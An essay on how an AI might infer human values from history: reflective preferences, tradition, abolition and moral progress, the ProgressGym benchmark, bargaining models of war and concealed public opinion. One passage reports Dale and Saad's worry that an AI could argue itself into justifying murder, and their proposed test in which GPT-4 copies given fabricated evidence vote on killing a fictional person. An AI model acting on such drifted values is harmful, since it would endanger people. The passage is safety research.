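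A defender can answer by correcting less of a person's ignorance. Lonnie can learn what milk does to a dehydrated traveller without knowing what it is like to be Amish. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation "short distance" if the person would readily agree with it once somebody explained it. Lonnie could hardly complain that such advice came from a stranger. This reply seems right, but it limits what the theory can do. Small corrections can show that bleeding doesn't cure yellow fever. They are much less likely to settle whether a nation should value glory above comfort, because people can disagree about that without anyone having made a simple mistake.

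### Looking for the rational person inside

Economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen otherwise. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that even these small corrections are problematic, because they treat a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. Psychologists have found many mechanisms that influence choice, but they have not found such an agent.

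One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students received a mug and said how much money they would take to give it up. Others, who had no mug, chose between a mug and various sums. Both groups faced the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with money, but the median value was $7.12 in the first group and $3.12 in the second. Having just received a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers chose a snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for the following week. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if the researchers asked in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. That doesn't show which kind of snack they truly prefer.

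Similarly, a government might demand far more to give up a province than it would have paid to acquire it. An AI that called this a bias would still have to decide which price reflected how much the government really valued the province.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive company has presumably made a mistake, and so has a treasury that pays double for identical rifles. In these cases we can rank the options by price, and that ranking doesn't depend on anyone's psychology.

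Hausman replied that we can often identify a mistake without assuming that people have an inner rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* describes his example of a woman who cares about her health but sometimes binges on sugar and immediately regrets it. We can tell from her other attitudes that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) conceded that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked, but maintained that his example makes sense only if there is an inner agent.

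*The Econ within or the Econ above* defines a person's corrected preferences as those she would have if her attitudes were coherent, with no circular preferences, for example. This meets the psychological objection, because the preferences need not come from any particular process in her head. But it doesn't determine a price for the mug, because valuing it consistently at $3.12, $5 or $7.12 would be equally coherent. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that economists' methods differ mainly in the axiom they use to infer welfare from behaviour. Some assume that a person's real preferences do not vary with context, and others that the consumer is sovereign, but neither assumption is derived from the behaviour itself.

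### When the order of reflection matters

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, considers people who learn the same things in different orders and end up with different values. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows the novel would convert her would call that brainwashing now but insight afterwards. It is hard to say whether careful reflection includes reading the book.

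A simple model shows how the order in which a person hears arguments can affect her view. Suppose she begins with no view on war, which we score as 0. She hears one argument for war and one against it, each worth 4 points, but gives an argument only half its weight if it contradicts her current view. If she hears the argument for war first, she moves to +4 and then back to +2. If she hears the argument against war first, she ends at −2. Hearing both again in the same order widens the gap, leaving her at +4 in the first case and −4 in the second.

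On the theories Carlsmith is criticising, what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after ideal reflection. Defenders of these theories therefore can't call a way of reflecting biased on the grounds that it leads to the wrong values. They might reply that giving unwelcome arguments half weight is a bias, so an ideal reasoner wouldn't do it. That reply would work if there were some independent truth about war that the bias could lead her away from.

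A person could choose her own method of reflection, but she may be torn between several or prefer one that protects her from unwelcome facts. Asking which method she would endorse after using it doesn't help either, because too many methods would pass. For example, someone brainwashed by a machine into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

Defenders can hope that most reasonable methods lead to similar answers. Yudkowsky makes this convergence a requirement, since the AI is supposed to leave options open where people's future values are unpredictable. Carlsmith agrees that there would probably be some consensus. For example, almost no plausible idealised version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those versions disagreed about much else. He suggests treating idealised selves as advisers whom a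 person may ignore. An AI could do this by telling someone what several better-informed versions of her would probably say and letting her decide.

### A disagreement about evidence or about the target?

Nobody has observed a fully informed person, so any estimate of what people would want on reflection has to start from what actual people have said and done, and then add a theory of how more knowledge and thought would change what they want. Harsanyi admits that we often lack reliable information about people's manifest preferences and "even more so" about their true ones. He also uses conduct as evidence of how strongly people want things. If a man risks his life to escape a despotic government that has barred him from university, Harsanyi takes this as a fairly sure sign that education matters enormously to him, and a defender of revealed preference would draw the same conclusion.

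Yudkowsky's AI might have had a complete readout of Fred's brain, which is far better evidence than his choice of box, but an AI studying the dead has only records. It also faces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because it cannot decide which acts were mistakes without already assuming something about what people wanted.

In practice, the two views use much the same evidence. Both require asking what people believed and what else they could have done. The reflective view gives more weight to choices people made slowly and with good information, but a good choice model does too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models that treat people as making sensible use of limited time and mental effort, and such models give more weight to decisions that follow longer deliberation. Russell also defines preferences as whatever people would want their lives to be like, which is already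 close to the reflective view.

The two sides disagree more about which preferences an AI should serve, a normative question, than about what people will do. Both expect a smoker who regrets his habit to smoke again tonight. But an AI that served his revealed preferences would buy the cigarettes, while one that served his reflective preferences would probably help him quit.

The choice of target also determines how anyone can check the AI's work. Ellis and Huang could score their agents by comparing predictions with participants' later choices. There is no such score for reflective preferences. The closest check is to give people information and time, then ask them again. In deliberative polls, researchers question a sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefings and discuss them in small groups. The results show what people think after a few days of reflection, which may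 be very different from what they would think with full information.

### Helping people reflect

AI researchers have begun to build reflection into how a system learns what someone wants. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested a language model that questions people about their judgements. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated character gather apples on a grid divided into orchards with different owners, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The model guessed what each person based these judgements on, suggested other things they might consider, and asked whether those mattered and why. A second study, with nine people, used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another.

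Each participant then judged 50 new cases. A language model given the whole conversation predicted these judgements 9% to 12% more accurately than a version without the reflective questions. This suggests that reflection helps people explain what they want. But there were only 30 participants, all from one university. They also judged the new cases after the conversation, so the questions may have changed their standards as well as revealing them, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

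Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this problem is unavoidable. They review evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question. More people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. After a difficult choice, people also tend to like the chosen option more, especially if their initial preference was weak. Any system that asks people what they want therefore has some influence on the answer. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on that influence. These include that an AI should not manipulate people and should change them only in ways that people endorse on reflection. This avoids having to predict a final set of preferences, but someone still has to decide whose endorsement counts, since a person whom an AI has changed may approve of the change.

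### Agreeing on norms instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would abandon preferences as the target altogether. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes cannot form one. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, but not find them equally good either. More reflection might not produce a preference, in which case the AI would have no preference to discover.

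In one proposed alternative, each AI system follows norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. An AI that prepares tax returns, for example, doesn't need to know whether humanity wants higher taxes. It could follow a rule that rich and poor might both accept, such as claiming every deduction the law allows and never hiding income. Different systems could follow different norms, so nobody would have to combine all of humanity's preferences into one ranking.

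This belongs to contractualism, a philosophical tradition that justifies rules by the agreement of the people who live under them. The fair principles that Gabriel favours rest on a similar idea, as does the work of Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent. Collins writes in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with this kind of agreement.

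In actual negotiations, the strong can push the weak into bad terms. John Rawls tried to prevent this by asking what principles people would choose if they did not know their own class, race or talents. But the answer depends on how they deal with risk. Suppose one rule gives three people 9, 9 and 1 units of well-being, and another gives each of them 5. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that someone who has an equal chance of being anyone and wants the highest expected well-being will reason as a utilitarian. Such a person will choose the first rule, because its average is about 6.3. Rawls argued that people would protect whoever ends up worst off, which favours the second. So an imagined agreement, like an imagined self, depends on how someone sets it up.

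Neuman treats preferences as evidence for alignment but not as its final standard. He suggests that language models could help people compare principles, find counterexamples and notice when their judgements conflict. He also warns that a model may produce a polished compromise that hides a real disagreement. For example, if farmers upstream and downstream need the same river in a dry year, they could agree that both sides deserve respect without settling when to open the sluice.

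History is useful to contractualists because it contains agreements that people have actually kept. If villages have shared a river under the same rule for two hundred years, that is some evidence that they find the rule acceptable. It is much weaker evidence if only the upstream village had guns, because the others may have followed the rule out of fear.

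## The case for learning from what lasted and how morals changed

The river rule counts as evidence because the villages have kept it for two hundred years. One summer of sharing water would be much weaker evidence, since the villagers might have dropped the rule the next spring. Conservatives such as Edmund Burke take the survival of an institution as a sign that people can live with it. Reformers take the direction in which moral beliefs have changed as a sign of what people want once they have learned more. Both look at what lasted or changed over time instead of averaging people's acts, so neither has to conclude that people like war because they have fought many wars.

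### Rules that nobody can explain

Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), warned against replacing inherited customs with new schemes. He thought each person's stock of reason was small, and that people would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and ages". By "prejudice" he meant roughly an inherited judgement that people have not worked out for themselves. In a passage reprinted in *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract*, he says that the English cherish a prejudice more the longer it has lasted, and that many thinkers look for the "latent wisdom" in prejudices.

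Suppose a hill village has always forbidden ploughing at the top of the slope, and nobody remembers why. An AI trying to raise the harvest might recommend ploughing there. If it had learned from Burke, it would first ask what the rule might be for, and might discover that the grass keeps soil from sliding onto the houses. The rule protects the villagers, though they may never have said they wanted this protection.

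The economist Friedrich Hayek described how such rules might arise. He thought human instincts suited small bands of hunters and gatherers. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), he says that nearly all later advance required people to break or repress some of those instinctive rules. In his account, the people who first adopted new rules did not understand them to be better, but the rules spread because the groups that followed them prospered more than others.

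This is a reason to respect rules that nobody can justify, but it is hard to use as evidence of what people want. If the surviving rules repress instincts, people may dislike following them. A group can also grow because its rules make it warlike, whether or not its members are content. Zywicki notes that Hayek never made clear whether better rules spread because people accepted them voluntarily or in some other way. A rule's spread is evidence of what neighbouring groups wanted if they copied it because they liked its results, but mainly evidence of what the winners wanted if those groups adopted it after losing a war.

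The philosopher John Gray objected that society has no mechanism that guarantees useful practices survive, whereas biology has natural selection. Whitman answers in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems* that natural selection does not guarantee the survival of useful traits either. Whitman is right, but his answer leaves Hayek with a weaker claim, because a rule that survived need only have been good enough for the group to carry on.

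### How slavery lasted

Slavery would be one of the best-tested institutions in history if age were the only test. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people in many civilisations questioned slavery and enslaved people periodically attacked it, but no moral campaign against it lasted or succeeded until the British movement of the 1700s.

An institution's age can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people are free to leave or change an institution. If it suits them, it has a 90% chance of lasting another generation, and if it doesn't, a 60% chance. After ten generations, the chances of survival are about 35% and 0.6%, so survival is strong evidence that the institution suits them. Now suppose an armed minority keeps the institution going whatever everyone else thinks, so that its chance of lasting another generation is 95% if it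 suits people and 93% if it doesn't. After ten generations, survival is only about 1.2 times as likely if the institution suits people as if it doesn't. The long history of slavery is therefore very weak evidence of whether enslaved people accepted it.

A follower of Burke can reply that an institution's age should count as evidence only where the people affected could have changed it. Burke himself did not defend slavery on the ground that it was old, and around 1780 he drafted a code to regulate the slave trade and gradually end it. This is a good reply, but it makes tradition much less useful as evidence, because few people had a say in most old institutions. An AI would have to find out who could have objected, and what they would have risked, before it could learn anything from an institution's age.

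### Kant's onlookers

The French Revolution horrified Burke, but it gave Immanuel Kant, watching from Prussia, a reason for hope. In *The Contest of Faculties* (1798), Kant allowed that the Revolution might fail, or might involve so much misery that no right-thinking person would repeat it. He based his argument on how people in other countries reacted rather than on what the revolutionaries did. These onlookers openly sympathised with the revolutionaries, although they had nothing to gain and could get into trouble for saying so. Kant took this sympathy to be universal and inferred that human beings share a common character. He also took it to be disinterested, and inferred that this character is moral, or at least has the makings of morality.

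Kant thought the onlookers were responding to the ideas that a people has the right to choose its own constitution and that people have a duty to seek a government that avoids wars of aggression. Burdman points out in *Between Enthusiasm and Sublimity* that Kant elsewhere held that overthrowing a sovereign always violates moral duty. So for him the Revolution could be wrong and still be evidence of something good in the people who admired it.

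Russell also hoped that machines would learn from people's reactions to what others do. By Kant's argument, a reaction is stronger evidence if the person gains nothing by it. If a war doubles a merchant's sales, an AI would learn less from his praise of the war than from his condemnation of it.

Kant's claim of universality is the weakest part of the argument, since Burke was also an onlooker and didn't share the feeling. People's silence is weak evidence of their views when speaking is dangerous, as with the protest march that police might fire on, so Kant could not know how many quiet Prussians agreed with Burke. A disinterested feeling also isn't necessarily moral. Many people who watched heretics burn had nothing to gain, and some of them cheered. Onlookers also don't suffer the consequences, and may approve of more bloodshed abroad than they would accept in their own street.

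### Learning that slavery was wrong

Many British campaigners against the slave trade were onlookers in Kant's sense, because they had neither owned slaves nor been enslaved. Recovered Histories' *Anti-Slavery Movement* describes how Thomas Clarkson collected evidence from sailors and displayed handcuffs, leg irons and thumbscrews at public meetings. In 1787 Ottobah Cugoano, who had been enslaved, published a book against slavery. Parliament received more than 300 petitions from England and 187 from Scotland. Abolitionists also urged people to stop eating West Indian sugar, a small sacrifice that expressed opposition to slavery through conduct as well as words.

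During the nineteenth century, the belief that people have a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013) that people reached this consensus by challenging existing principles through lawsuits, protests and revolutions as well as arguments. Argument alone seems to have achieved little. According to a summary of Anderson (2015), appeals to the Golden Rule largely failed to overcome the biases that racism and inequality had produced. A slaveholder could accept the rule and still insist that his slaves were content.

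Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, names two ways to discover better norms: reducing bias and conducting "experiments in living", in which people try out new arrangements. Emancipation led to several such experiments. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, finds that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms of their work and won more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them. In Jamaica, many left the plantations to farm their own plots. Planters saw sugar production fall and called emancipation a failure, but the people growing their own food had reason to disagree. The result of such an experiment depends on what counts as success, and Anderson wants everyone affected to help decide that.

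Enslaved people's revolts had long shown that they wanted freedom. The later change was mostly in what free people wanted and whose wants the law served, so it would be misleading to say that humanity gradually came to want abolition. An AI that gave enslaved people equal standing in 1700 would not have needed to wait for free people's views to change before recognizing the case for abolition.

The trend might also never have begun. Brown argues that if abolition had been inevitable, several independent movements for it should have arisen, but only one did. In his account, summarised in Revolution 250 Podcast's *Moral Capital*, the American Revolution made people on both sides of the Atlantic argue about power and justice, and abolition offered Britons a way to restore their moral standing. Force later helped the cause to spread. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports to seize slave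 ships, and Brazil outlawed the slave trade that year. Power explains much of slavery's survival, and it can also explain part of abolition's success.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer a more general reason for caution in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that people tend to extend concern to outsiders when they feel safe and withdraw it when they fear attack, disease or scarcity. If so, a century of widening sympathy may show what people want in good conditions. A long famine could reverse the trend even if no one had found a mistake in it.

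### Which trend counts as progress?

Moral change does not always go one way. Ryrie (2015) explains in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* that people had long regarded slavery as a tolerable evil. When that consensus broke down, some Protestants opposed slavery more forcefully while others defended it more idealistically. An AI studying the American South in 1850 could have concluded that opinion was moving towards slavery. To ignore that trend because slavery is wrong, it would need to already have the moral standard it was supposed to learn from history.

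Anderson tries to avoid this circularity by judging how a change came about. If people changed their minds because they learned or discovered something, that is a reason to think the change is progress. The defence of slavery does badly on this test. Southern states suppressed abolitionist writing, and many made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, so the people with most to say against slavery had little chance to be heard. One can see that this process was flawed without first assuming that slavery is wrong.

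Someone who believes some people are born to rule may deny that listening to everyone reduces bias. Anderson's defenders could answer that slaveholders would not have let an opponent judge his own lawsuit against them, so they already accepted that an interested party makes a poor judge. This answer still relies on a moral assumption, but far more people accept it than believed slavery was wrong.

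In *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, Kenward and Sinclair (2021) judge changes in values by their results instead. Under their "Minimal Principle", a change is progress if it alters behaviour so that catastrophic, large-scale suffering becomes much less likely, without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. They intend this to identify only some cases of progress. The principle is plausible, but it assumes that suffering is bad and that rights matter. An AI could use it to recognise certain improvements in the historical record, but could not have derived it from the record alone.

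### What if evolution gave us our values?

Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Dale and Saad use this example to explain evolutionary debunking arguments. Natural selection shaped many of our values, and it favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not that was morally right. One could say much the same about Hayek's cultural selection, since a group can prosper under unjust rules.

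These arguments mainly concern the normative question. A mother wants to protect her child even if evolution explains why she does. But an AI meant to act only on justified values would have to decide whether such explanations undermine any of them.

One reply is that the arguments would also undermine beliefs we have good reason to keep. Another is that it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up a large part of what we believe. The second reply still allows narrower challenges, such as the claim that people discount the interests of animals because of an evolved bias towards their own group.

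Evolution might also pose less of a challenge to moral beliefs if moral truths depended on human attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do, because there would then be no separate truth for evolved beliefs to miss. Dale and Saad doubt that this would fully protect those beliefs. Suppose moral truth is whatever people would accept after ideal reflection, and someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. If facts about evolution would lead people to abandon that belief on reflection, those facts would still count against it.

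A capable AI could come across these arguments and change its values. Dale and Saad think it safer for an AI to change too little than too much, because people can correct a missed improvement later but may not survive a catastrophic change. They propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks that acts only when most or all of its members agree. To test one, they suggest giving three copies of the language model GPT-4 fabricated evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person, who is in fact fictional, for a slightly larger budget, and under a unanimity rule one vote against would prevent the killing.

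This is a sensible precaution against an AI that convinces itself that murder is justified. But it assumes, as Dale and Saad acknowledge, that acting is riskier than waiting for a while. In 1791 the House of Commons voted 163 to 88 against abolishing the slave trade. Parliament did not abolish it until 1807, and the delay harmed the people who were shipped as slaves in the meantime.

### Machines that hold morals in place

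AI could also make people slower to change their minds. Kenward and Sinclair argue that companies will tend to build machines that share their users' values, because people trust machines whose judgements match their own. Users will then leave some moral decisions to the machines, just as some non-religious Jews ask rabbis to settle medical dilemmas, and reformers will have less chance to influence those decisions. Kenward and Sinclair compare the danger to English employment law, which still contains rules that lawyers devised for masters and servants.

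Learning from conduct could make this worse, because people's stated values tend to be more progressive than their behaviour. For example, algorithms trained on past hiring decisions have discriminated against women even where the recruiters said they opposed sexism. A manager who follows such an algorithm may feel he has done the right thing without having to change.

Designers could give the machine more progressive values, but Kenward and Sinclair see two problems with this. A small group of engineers would choose values for everyone, with less democratic legitimacy than if they tried to reflect prevailing norms. People also tend to resent do-gooders, especially when their advice is unwelcome, and to discount the opinions of outsiders. The sugar boycott could spread partly because people saw their neighbours go without sugar, and a machine can't set that kind of example.

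Kenward and Sinclair admit they had little direct evidence, because few machines were making moral decisions in 2021. Their case relies mostly on research into how people respond to other people and to automated systems. They also accept that machines with progressive values might sometimes help.

### An attempt to build moral change into AI

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, share the worry that AI will entrench present-day values, and propose training it to track how values change. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and speeches dating from 1221 to 2022. They then further trained a smaller and a larger version of the language model Llama 3 on the texts of each of the nine centuries, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past.

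Each model's values were measured with 5,104 questions, such as whether a student who has missed an assignment should invent a family tragedy as an excuse. The answers produce 19 numbers, which measure things like how much weight the model gives to loyalty. Two models count as similar if their numbers are in similar proportions.

An AI then moves through the centuries one at a time, learning from the preferences of each century's model. Qiu and colleagues set three tasks:

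- **Follow:** The AI should match the values of the current century.
- **Predict:** The AI should match the values of later centuries, with more credit for matching those further ahead.
- **Coevolve:** The human stand-in also learns from the AI, and the score depends on how well the stand-in keeps up with the values of later centuries.

They compared *lifelong* methods, which retrain the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive, with *extrapolative* methods, which forecast future preferences and train the AI on the forecast. Suppose the answer "slavery is wrong" scores −1 in one century, which rejects it, and +1 in the next, which accepts it. Simple linear extrapolation adds the same change again and forecasts +3, so the training data will include this preference three times. The second-order method fits a curve through the scores from three centuries and forecasts two centuries ahead.

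They combined each method with two standard ways of training a model on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to score answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on comparisons between answers. The table gives the best score for each combination.

| Task and highest possible score | Training | Lifelong | Linear extrapolation | Second-order extrapolation |
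|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow (8) | RLHF | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Follow (8) | DPO | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Predict (45) | RLHF | 23.3 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Predict (45) | DPO | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Coevolve (45) | RLHF | 38.6 | Failed | Failed |
| Coevolve (45) | DPO | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

In every test, either following current values or using the second-order method did better than linear extrapolation. Qiu and colleagues take this as a warning against trusting simple intuitions about moral progress. The choice of training method mattered at least as much, since DPO beat RLHF in 13 of 15 direct comparisons. A lifelong method got the highest score for prediction, even though it makes no predictions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and they ran these tests only on the smaller models.

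The second-order method is not obviously a better account of moral change, even where it scored higher, because a curve fitted through three points can easily make a lasting reform look temporary. Suppose three successive centuries score −1, +1 and +1 on "slavery is wrong". The formula that Qiu and colleagues give produces a forecast of −5 two centuries later, a strong prediction that people will accept slavery again. Linear extrapolation would forecast +1.

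The historical models are also weak stand-ins. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the texts are overwhelmingly in English, that the mix of sources changes over time, and that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Llama 3 had learned from modern text before Qiu and colleagues trained it on old books, a problem that vintage language models are meant to avoid. The thirteenth-century model's answer to a question about God and the king has a sentence that begins "In many monarchies", as a modern encyclopedia might. The models' basic moral values were similar across the centuries. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this part of morality has been fairly stable, but the models' shared modern origin could also explain the similarity.

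Extrapolation would have another limitation even with perfect models of the past. It can strengthen or weaken answers people already give, but it can't easily produce a new moral concept, and Qiu and colleagues think new concepts have been a main source of moral progress. They suggest AI might help by reasoning about moral philosophy.

They describe their approach as neutral about the direction of progress. But for two of the three tasks, they measure progress by closeness to the values of later centuries, which treats whatever came later as better. If slavery had returned in the twenty-first century, an AI would have scored higher for predicting it.

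## What wars and atrocities are evidence of

People sacrifice more in war than in almost anything else, so if sacrifices reveal strong wants, wars should reveal a great deal. Many historians and political scientists think that most wars were wanted, in the sense that the leaders who started them thought the gamble was worth the likely losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that this cannot be the whole explanation, because even when the gamble is worth taking, both sides would do better to agree beforehand to roughly the settlement the war would produce and avoid the losses of fighting.

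### A deal that both sides prefer to war

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A 0.10 of the territory's value and B 0.15. On average, war is then worth:

A: 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50

B: 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25

A prefers any share above 0.50 to war. B prefers any share above 0.25, which leaves up to 0.75 for A. So both prefer any split that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs of war are *c*A and *c*B, both sides prefer any split that gives A between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two costs.

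The result depends on three assumptions that Fearon considers mild. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two states estimate it differently. Second, leaders do not prefer a 50% chance of getting everything to a guarantee of getting half, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have. Third, the states can divide what they are disputing, or compensate each other with money or other concessions, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska.

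The model also shows what a desire for war would look like. If A enjoyed fighting so much that war brought it a net benefit of 0.20 instead of a cost of 0.10, war would be worth 0.80 to A. B would concede at most 0.75, so no split would satisfy both. To judge whether a state wanted war, an AI should therefore look at the offers the state turned down. If a government refuses a settlement that is better than anything it expects to win by fighting, and it trusts the other side to honor the deal, it probably wants something from the war itself.

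### Why states fight anyway

One explanation is that each side knows things the other does not. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B's losses from war would be 0.15 and a 20% chance that they would be only 0.05. In the second case, B would fight rather than let A have more than 0.65. A can therefore be sure of getting 0.65 if it demands that much. If it demands 0.75, there is an 80% chance that B accepts and a 20% chance of a war worth 0.50 to A. The larger demand is worth 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70 on average, so A makes it despite the risk. If war comes, both states would have preferred a split of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B.

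A could ask B how much it minds fighting, but B would claim not to mind much, whatever the truth, to get a better deal. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a government has to do something a bluffing government would be afraid to do, such as mobilising its army. Mobilising makes war more likely, even if the government is doing it to get a better peace.

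Fearon's clearest historical case is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Suppose the Russians' estimate was 90%, and the losses from fighting equaled 10% of the value of whatever was in dispute for Russia and 15% for Japan. Russia would then have insisted on at least 80% and Japan on at least 35%, which adds up to more than there was to divide.

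Before the Russo-Japanese War, the Tsar and his advisers saw an Asian war as a waste of resources, and Japan repeatedly offered a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. But the Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own army had improved. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about this, and Japan couldn't reveal its plan of attack as proof without ruining the plan. An AI that inferred from the war that both governments wanted to fight would be wrong about both.

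A second explanation is that states cannot always trust each other to keep an agreement. Suppose a rising state would have a 30% chance of winning a war against its rival this year but a 70% chance from next year onward, and that war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over. If the rival attacks now, it can expect 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 of the original value. If it waits, the rising state will soon be able to insist on 0.56, leaving the rival 0.44. If the rival cares much more about the long run than about this year, it attacks. Both states would prefer a permanent split of 0.65 for the rival and 0.35 for the rising state, since war now would give them 0.56 and 0.24. But nothing will stop the rising state from demanding more once it is stronger.

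Fearon points out that a declining state in this position fears a bad peace more than an invasion. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had controlled much of the region's oil, it could have set terms that Americans would have disliked.

### Powell's refinement

Fearon had allowed in principle for a third explanation, that some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided. Robert Powell replied in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the states could always draw lots. In the first example, a lottery that gave A the whole territory 60% of the time would be worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, which is better than war for both. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize, so this too is a problem of trust. Powell found the same mechanism in preventive wars, in wars where striking first brings a large advantage, and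 in disputes over places like the Golan Heights, which make their owner stronger in the next dispute. In each case, war can break out if power is about to shift by more than the states would save by keeping the peace.

He also thought that scholars had relied too much on hidden information to explain war. It explains long civil wars badly, because after a few years the fighters know each other's strength and determination well. It is also an odd explanation for the war in 1939. Through the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions without knowing how much would satisfy Hitler. As the British became surer of what he wanted, they became more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's wish for land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

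A war is therefore fairly good evidence of what the parties sought and feared, but much weaker evidence that either side wanted war. Japan cared about Korea, and Britain feared a Europe that Hitler controlled. In 1939, Hitler wanted conquests and was ready to fight for them, while Britain wanted neither the conquests nor the war, so an average of what they wanted would not describe either side.

### Leaders and the people they govern

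Fearon's model treats each state as a single actor, but the people who choose a war may gain more from it and lose less than everyone else. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) defines a leader's political bias as their share of the gains from war divided by their share of the costs.

Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 20 from the loser. On average, each country gains 10 in spoils and loses 20, for a net loss of 10. But a ruler who would keep 30% of the spoils and bear 10% of the losses expects to gain 3 and lose 2, so he prefers war. His bias, the ratio of those two shares, is 3.

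The other country could still buy peace if its leader was unbiased and the two countries could make a binding agreement. A payment of 4 would give the ruler 1.2, slightly more than the 1 he expects from war, and would cost the other country much less than the 10 it expects to lose. If both rulers had a bias of 3, both would want war and no payment would prevent it, although war would leave both countries poorer.

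Jackson and Morelli find that two unbiased leaders can always avoid war if they can make payments and binding agreements. Elected leaders can be biased as well as dictators, since they may expect a war to help them win the next election. Voters may have a reason to choose a belligerent leader, because neighbours will pay more to keep him from attacking. So people who elect a hawk may be hoping for concessions without a war.

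Leaders are not to blame for everything, though. Glaeser (2006), in *The Political Economy of Warfare*, notes that wars are often popular with citizens who have little to gain and may lose a great deal. It is hard to know how much of that popularity is real.

### Support that people fake

The economist Timur Kuran studied why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he distinguishes a person's public preference, the one she expresses openly, from her private preference, the one she would express in a secret ballot. When she chooses what to say in public, she weighs the rewards and punishments she expects against the discomfort of hiding what she thinks. If her public and private preferences differ, Kuran calls this preference falsification.

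Suppose ten people all privately oppose a war. The first two will speak out once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Nobody speaks, so an observer takes all ten for supporters. If the first person then becomes a little braver and speaks without waiting, the second joins him, then the third, and soon all ten are protesting, even though what they want has barely changed.

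Kuran thinks something like this happened in Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would probably survive. Afterwards people found it easy to explain why the revolution was inevitable. An AI that learned from histories written later would also have the benefit of hindsight, and might overestimate how visible the discontent had been.

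Researchers can sometimes measure hidden opinions. In April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Chapkovski and Schaub ran a list experiment with an online sample of 3,000 Russians (*Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, 2022). Half saw three items, such as monthly payments to poor families, and said how many they supported, but not which. The other half saw the same items and a fourth, "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine". If the first group supported 1.10 items on average and the second 1.63, the difference would mean that 53% supported the fourth item, although no individual had revealed a view.

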